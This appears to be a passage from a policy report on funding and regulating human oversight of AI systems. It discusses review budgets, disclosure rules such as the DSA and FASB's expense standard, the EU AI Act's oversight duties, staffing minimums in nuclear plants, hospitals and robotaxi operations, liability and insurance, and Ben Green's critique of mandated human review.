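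Critics could reasonably say that a fixed reserve would preserve useless work. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* projects that, at a clinic following 600 implanted heart monitors, AI would cut the time spent on alerts that needed no action from 956 hours a year to 397. A budget fixed at 956 hours would spend about $29,000 a year on 559 hours of unneeded review. Before releasing that money, the clinic should check that the AI is not also discarding alerts that matter.

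The reserve should expire or shrink when evidence shows that less review is enough. Chatrath and colleagues used a procedure to find how much review an AI system needs to reach a reliability target, and that procedure could help set the reserve's new size.

Managers can also undermine a reserve without taking money from it directly. They could give its reviewers ordinary support work, or leave posts empty until the unspent money returns to the general budget. Reporting vacancies and hours of completed review to the board would make these tactics harder to hide. A reserve also offers little protection if the person who controls it reports to the executive who wants the saving.

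### Organisations that monitor without special accounts

Some organisations already oversee AI well without these methods, judging by their published accounts. UW Health in Wisconsin uses dashboards and weekly reviews to monitor software that writes notes from doctors' conversations with patients. After a change to a note template, the accuracy of the diagnosis codes fell from 79% to 35%, according to Wang and Wang. The monitoring team noticed, and the hospital redesigned the template and trained the users. This required staff with the time to investigate and the authority to make changes, and an ordinary departmental budget can pay for such staff.

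Other institutions are less consistent. Specialists interviewed for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* said that most institutions used improvised methods. One specialist at a major academic medical centre recalled that, about five years earlier, the centre had monitored nothing. DHInsights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) reports that nearly all health systems now have a process for examining AI before launch, but that it is less clear who checks a tool 18 months later.

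Special accounts would add paperwork for an organisation like UW Health and might change little. They are more useful in an organisation where nobody knows who checked a system last month or which budget paid for the check. That organisation could start with a week of time records and a random sample of live outputs. These would cost little and provide the figures used in all five methods.

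## Disclosure rules, minimum staffing and liability

The accounting methods described so far protect oversight only if managers adopt them, and a company has little reason to do so when others bear most of the harm its AI systems cause. Governments can require companies to publish their staffing or their failures, set a minimum amount of oversight, or make companies pay for the damage their systems do. Versions of all three already exist, though the best evidence of their effects comes from mines and hospitals.

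### Counting moderators by language

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must publish a report at least every six months showing how many people moderate content in each official EU language, according to the text reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 42 DSA*. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) adds that the reports must cover the moderators' qualifications, language skills, training and support. This reporting duty made the falling moderator counts at TikTok and Meta public.

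The law sets no minimum number of moderators, so a platform with no Maltese moderators can comply by reporting that it has none. The law also covers only the EU's official languages, which excludes Arabic even though it is widely spoken in the EU. Haj Taleb, in *Making the Digital Service Act Work in Arabic*, wants the EU to close this gap.

Outside researchers have begun to use companies' moderator counts. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares the counts at six companies with estimates of how much people post in each language. For the same amount of content, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had between 7.5% (on X) and 55% (on YouTube) as many moderators as English. Much of the Spanish and Portuguese content comes from Latin America, so these ratios depend partly on where each company's moderators work and which ones it counts.

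Nobody knows whether the duty has changed what platforms do. TikTok and Meta made large cuts while it applied to them, but they might have cut more without it. Headcount is also a poor measure of quality when software is improving, as Meta says its AI is.

### What the new US expense rule will show

FASB's new standard, ASU 2024-03, requires listed companies to break down their expenses. KPMG's *Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses (DISE)* (2025) gives the start date as financial years beginning after 15 December 2026, with quarterly reports following a year later. Most companies will therefore publish their first breakdown in early 2028.

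A company must show how much of each expense line in its income statement went on five things, which Forvis Mazars' *Details on FASB's New Public Company Expense Disclosures* lists as purchases of inventory, employee compensation, depreciation, amortisation of intangible assets, and a category for oil and gas producers. Weaver's *FASB's New Guidance on Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses* explains that the company only has to describe the rest in words.

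FASB's expense disclosure standard counts only payments to people who meet its definition of an employee as employee compensation, according to RSM's *FASB issues final guidance on disaggregated expense disclosures*. A supplier's fee for review work would therefore normally fall into the remainder, outside the compensation figure. If a retailer replaced ten reviewers employed at $50,000 each with a contractor charging the same total, $500,000 would normally move from compensation to the remainder.

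| Within one expense line | Own reviewers | Contractor's reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Employee compensation | $6.0m | $5.5m |
| Depreciation and amortisation | $1.0m | $1.0m |
| Remainder, described in words | $3.0m | $3.5m |

An investor would see pay fall by half a million dollars and might conclude that the retailer had automated something. If the retailer later cancels the contract and stops reviewing altogether, the remainder drops back to $3.0 million, and the investor could just as easily attribute that drop to a cheaper software licence.

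Even when the reviewers are employees, their wages are combined with everyone else's on that expense line. The rule does not cover private companies, so it would not have revealed the call-centre workers behind Nate, the shopping app. The standard will help investors compare companies' wage bills, as FASB intended, but they will learn very little from it about oversight.

### Mine-safety records in financial reports

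The best test of whether disclosure changes behaviour involves US mines. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires listed companies that own mines to include their safety citations in their financial reports. They must also file a special notice whenever an inspector issues an "imminent danger order", which signals a particularly serious breach. The mine-safety regulator already published all this information on its website, so the law changed only where it appeared.

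*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to make these disclosures with mines whose owners did not. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13% at the affected mines relative to the others. Productivity fell by 0.9%.

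Investors seem to have been the reason. Fund managers read company filings, but few read the mine regulator's website. When a company reported an imminent danger order in a financial filing, mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on that website. The typical share price also fell by an extra 1.4 percentage points.

The two groups of mines had different kinds of owner, and an explosion at a listed company's mine killed 29 people a few months before the law passed, which could have made other listed owners more careful even without the law. Mine operators report their own injuries, so some of the 13% drop could be under-reporting. But government inspectors issue the citations, and those fell by nearly as much. Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, also objects that a safety rule for listed companies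 leaves out everyone who works in a privately owned mine.

Two studies of coal mines show what happened when the pressure came from somewhere else.

| What changed | Injuries or accidents | Productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Safety records in financial reports | 13% fewer | 0.9% lower |
| A citation for a "flagrant" violation, with a fine of up to $220,000 | 20% fewer | 6% lower |
| A disaster at another mine in the same state, two years on | 18% to 80% fewer | 11% lower |

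The second row comes from *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* (2020), which values the lost output at 1.3 times the savings from fewer injuries. The third comes from *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, where the lost output cost about 2.5 times the value of the extra safety. Disclosure looks cheap by comparison, although the studies cover different mines and the valuations depend heavily on the price they put on a life.

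A similar rule for AI would need a record of failures to disclose, and for most AI systems nobody counts them. Mining companies published failures that an inspector had found, whereas the DSA focuses on how many people a platform employs. A closer copy of the mining rule would make a company publish, in the same report as its profits, the error rate that independent auditors found in a random sample of its AI system's decisions.

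### The EU AI Act's overseers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. An ordinary refund chatbot is probably outside this category.

The Act divides the duty between two parties. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider, which develops the system, must design it so that people can effectively oversee it in use. The oversight measures must fit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The article sets a minimum number of people only for remote biometric systems, such as face recognition in a crowd. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

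The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, which uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, and must suspend it and tell the authorities if there is reason to think it presents a serious risk. But the article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, and it sets no headcount, review rate or time per case.

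Suppose a bank gives one well-trained employee the power to overrule its credit-scoring system, which makes 200,000 decisions a year. If she looked at every decision, she would have about 30 seconds for each. A regulator would have to argue case by case whether that counts as effective oversight. A deployer that breaks these duties could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, so the law gives a finance director a reason to fund the post, but much less guidance on whether to fund a second one.

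*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes teams that offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. A chart shows who is responsible, but not whether that person has time for oversight or ever overrules the system.

None of this applies yet. The EU amended the Act in May 2026, postponing the start to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, timeline updated October 2026). The EU delayed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows the standards is presumed to comply, but by October only one, on quality management, had been published. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU only bought itself time and left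 demands she considers excessive in place.

### Control rooms and hospital wards

Other industries do set minimum staffing numbers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long required a plant with one operating reactor to have at least two licensed senior operators and two licensed reactor operators on every shift. A senior operator must be in the control room whenever the reactor is running, and a licensed person must be at the controls. Staffing those four positions around the clock takes about 17 people working 40 hours a week, not counting cover for leave or training.

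A company that wants fewer operators can apply for an exemption, and the NRC's *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests from the Nuclear Power Plant Licensed Operator Staffing Requirements* (2005) sets out the analysis the agency expects. The applicant describes how the plant will run, including in emergencies, and decides which functions to give to machines and which to people. It then analyses the people's tasks, works out how many jobs they require, and tests whether a crew of that size can cope.

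NuScale had to justify its control-room staffing to the NRC for its small reactors, which are designed to shut down and cool themselves without an operator or outside power. It first planned six licensed operators for a control room running up to 12 reactors. In 2021, after further analysis and simulator tests, the NRC accepted three. No NuScale plant has operated yet, so the test results are still predictions. But NuScale had to show how much work remained before it could count the posts as saved, whereas a typical AI project counts the savings first.

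Evidence on the effects of minimum staffing rules comes from hospitals. In 2016 the Australian state of Queensland limited the number of patients per nurse on many adult wards to an average of four during the day and seven at night. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality, readmissions, and length of stay* (McHugh et al., 2021) compared 27 hospitals that had to meet these limits with 28 that did not. The odds of a patient dying within 30 days fell by 11% at the hospitals that had to meet the limits and did not change significantly at the others.

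The study estimates that the policy avoided 145 deaths. The extra nurses cost about A$33 million, while shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved about A$69 million. Without those savings, the policy would have cost about A$230,000 per death avoided. The government chose which hospitals had to comply, so those hospitals may have been improving for other reasons, but the study is still strong evidence that a staffing rule can help.

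Much of the money came back to the hospital system that paid the nurses. Employers of AI reviewers often don't recover money this way, because the customer keeps the benefit of a corrected refund. Nurses also treat the patients they watch, so nobody can derive a suitable ratio for AI reviewers from these results.

Minimum staffing rules can also push employers towards lower-paid staff. Chen and Grabowski (2015), in *Intended and unintended consequences of minimum staffing standards for nursing homes*, studied rules in California and Ohio that counted every hour of direct care equally, whoever provided it. Total nursing hours rose by 5% on average, but homes relied more on aides relative to professional nurses and cut staff who did not provide direct care. Even so, serious breaches of care standards became less common under the rules.

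An AI company under a headcount rule would also be tempted to replace experts with beginners, and the mammogram experiment suggests that its average accuracy might hardly change if it did. A regulator could instead add known errors to the material that reviewers check and require them to catch a certain share. The company could then employ a few experts or many beginners, as long as they caught enough of the errors.

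### Utah's prescribing pilot

A rule can also let oversight shrink as experience grows. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026), in "Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions", describes the stages:

| Patients | Physician's review |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
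| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

This arrangement addresses the budgeting problem that ruined the plans for Amazon's Just Walk Out, where people were expected to become unnecessary by a certain stage but were still needed. Here the early review is a condition of the pilot, and some review continues after the last stage. The early review also costs little, since at five minutes a prescription, a physician could check the first 100 in about eight hours.

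The patient counts are small for finding rare errors. If the physician found no harmful prescriptions among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. If there were still none after 500, it could be as high as 0.6%, or 60 in every 10,000 patients. That may be acceptable here, because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. For stronger drugs, a state would want larger counts and would want to tie each relaxation to the errors found as well as to the number of patients treated.

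### A staffing ratio for robotaxis

California came close to setting a numerical rule for remote assistance. The March 2026 version of the state's SB 1246 would have required one remote worker for every three robotaxis at all times, with a $5,000 penalty per violation, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246* (2026). A later amendment relaxed the ratio to one for every five (California Legislature, *SB 1246*).

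The table applies the proposed ratios to Waymo's whole fleet of 3,000 vehicles, using the earlier assumptions of $30 an hour and 4.2 full-time workers per seat.

| Vehicles per agent | Agents on duty | Full-time workers | Cost per ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 (Waymo, February 2026) | 70 | 294 | $0.88 |
| 5 | 600 | 2,520 | $7.60 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 4,200 | $12.60 |

Most of the extra agents would have nothing to do for most of a shift, and Bainbridge's account of monitoring suggests they probably wouldn't stay alert. The Reason Foundation objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* that a fixed ratio ignores how often the cars request help, per mile or per trip. That seems right, because a ratio that provides enough agents for cars that need help every five miles would require far too many for cars that need it every 500.

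The sponsors had a real problem in mind, though. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, city officials trying to reach Waymo waited on hold for up to 53 minutes. By June 2026 the bill had replaced the ratio with a requirement for enough staff to respond immediately to every call and incident, according to the California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026). The committee still thought some of the bill arbitrary, such as a rule that outside contractors supplying technicians had to employ at least 50 of them.

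The governor signed the bill on 30 September. *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (San Francisco County Transportation Authority, 2026) summarises what companies must do from July 2028. They must send a local technician when emergency officials ask for one, and report their response times to the state every quarter. A company can be fined up to $10,000 if its car blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes after such a request. Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a US licence. This rule may not affect Waymo's agents in the Philippines, who give advice but don't drive.

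Response-time standards suit this kind of work better than staffing ratios. They limit how long a stranded passenger or a fire crew waits, and a company can meet them with more staff or better software. They would not catch a quick wrong answer like the one that sent a Waymo past a school bus.

Washington, DC, may return to staffing ratios under a revised bill of November 2026, which would let the city's taxi regulator set them and limit remote operators' hours (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*).

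Federal rules are further away. When Senator Edward Markey published the companies' refusals to disclose how often their staff step in, he promised a bill on where remote staff work, their qualifications, connection delays and reporting (Office of Senator Edward Markey (2026)). He does not appear to have introduced it. He also asked NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, to investigate. In January he introduced a separate bill, the AV Safety Data Act, which would make companies report miles travelled, unplanned stops and certain injuries. In July a House member proposed national standards for how robotaxis deal with emergency crews (ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026)).

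Another federal bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, could undo the state rules by limiting what states and cities can require of self-driving cars. A House committee passed it 12 to 11 in February 2026 (Smart Cities Dive, 2026).

### Damages and insurance

Liability law makes a company pay for some of the harm it causes, but leaves the company to decide how many people to employ and how to avoid those payments most cheaply. In the earlier refund example, the company paid for full review only if it bore more than $125 of each $200 loss. It would therefore do so if courts reliably awarded every wronged customer $200.

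Courts are not that reliable. If one wronged customer in ten claims and wins, the company pays $20 per error on average, and a review that costs $1 is worth 16 cents to it. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, give the standard economic remedy:

damages = harm ÷ probability that the company has to pay

If one in ten customers claimed successfully, awarding each of them $2,000 would again make the company pay the full $200 per error on average. The jury in Benavides v. Tesla awarded far more than the victims' losses, while the tribunal in Moffatt v. Air Canada awarded little more than the difference in fare.

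The formula fails for harms that nobody notices, such as a wrongly rejected job application, because the probability of a claim is close to zero, so the damages would have to be enormous. Other harms are noticed but too small to pursue. If 10,000 customers each lose $50 and a claim takes a day, the company keeps $500,000. A group action can combine such losses into one case, as happened with Robodebt, but somebody first has to discover that the same fault caused them.

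The law may also exclude the kind of loss involved. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and is due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, makes it easier for victims to prove that a complex product was defective. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses or discrimination, which are the most common harms caused by refund bots and recruitment systems.

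Timing is the other weakness, and insurance can help with it. Suppose a company has a one-in-twenty chance each year of a $10 million claim. A manager who stays three years has an 86% chance of seeing none, so he may think that spending $200,000 a year on reviewers is a waste. Now suppose an insurer charges $900,000 a year without reviewers and $600,000 with them. The reviewers now save the company $100,000 a year after their wages, and the lower premium appears in the same budget period as those wages.

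Liability insurance gives a company a reason to fund oversight only if the insurer can tell good oversight from bad and sets the premium accordingly. If the premium is the same either way, the company has less reason to fund oversight than it would without insurance, because it no longer pays even for the claims that succeed. In Caskey and Ozel's study of workplace injuries, higher insurance costs seemed to restrain managers, but insurers have decades of records on such injuries and very few on wrong answers from chatbots.

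Liability can also discourage a company from checking its AI system's decisions for errors. If a company's audit finds that it wrongly refused 500 customers, it faces 500 possible claimants, whose lawyers could use the audit as evidence. A legislature could counter this by reducing penalties for companies that find their own errors and promptly compensate the people affected.

### Green's case against requiring human oversight

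Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks rules that require human oversight can do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies from around the world. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that officials be able to overrule the software, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. All of them rely on people being able to spot an algorithm's mistakes, and Green reviews evidence that they mostly can't.

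The second step in his argument matters more for budgets. If the overseers can't do the job, the requirement still makes the system look safe, so an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm that it might otherwise have had to defend or abandon. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can both blame the official who approved the decision. After the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, for example, prosecutors charged the operator, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but did not charge Uber.

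A company that hires a reviewer mainly to satisfy a rule tends to hire the cheapest one the rule allows. Her pay appears in the budget, so the accounts look complete, but she may catch almost nothing.

Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could proceed only with approval. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) shows that US policy is moving in the opposite direction and making human review the default safeguard for AI in government.

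There are good replies to this argument. People do sometimes work well with AI, as the radiologists in the Swedish mammography trial did. Green's evidence concerns government decisions, many of them about people's future behaviour, where officials may not learn for years, if ever, whether they were right.

Limited budgets may also cause part of the failure. In 2025 Green himself said that overseers are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025)). More funding can fix a shortage of time, but the experiments suggest that time is only part of the problem, since people checking the browser agent missed nearly half the wrong answers under little pressure to hurry.

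The AI Act tries to address the criticism by requiring that overseers have training and authority, and that providers help them stay aware of their tendency to trust the machine. Awareness alone is a weak remedy, because training does little to help people find rare targets. The Act's design duties are more promising, because a system that shows its assumptions or flags its doubtful answers gives the overseer something specific to check.

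Under Robodebt, removing the officials who checked each file did great damage, which suggests that a rule requiring them would have helped. But averaging people's income was unlawful from the start, and a review of the kind Green proposes could have stopped the scheme before it sent any letters. A rule could require both the review and the officials. Green's argument is strongest against a rule that accepts a person's presence as proof of oversight, and it is much weaker when the agency has to measure what that person catches.

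### What the rules cost small companies

The cost of complying with a rule often depends little on the size of the company. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the European Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. At the lower figure, a recruitment firm that bore the whole cost would pay about €48 per applicant in the first year if it screened 500 applicants, and about 5 cents if it screened 500,000. In practice, the supplier would bear some of the cost and could spread it over many customers.

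Minimum staffing has a similar effect. Under California's first proposal, a start-up with six robotaxis would have needed two remote workers on duty, which takes more than eight full-time employees to cover around the clock. Small companies could share a contractor's agents if the rules allow it.

Rules differ in how they treat smaller organisations. The DSA's staffing duty applies only to the largest platforms, and the 2026 amendments to the AI Act simplify some duties for smaller organisations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. FASB refused a request for similar relief and applied its expense standard to small listed companies too.

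Exempting small lenders has a drawback, because their wrongful refusals harm applicants as much as a large bank's do. Requiring lenders to recheck a random sample of decisions would be less of a burden than requiring a fixed staff post, and would not need an exemption. At eight minutes per decision, someone outside the lending team could recheck all 300 decisions a small lender makes in a year in about a week.
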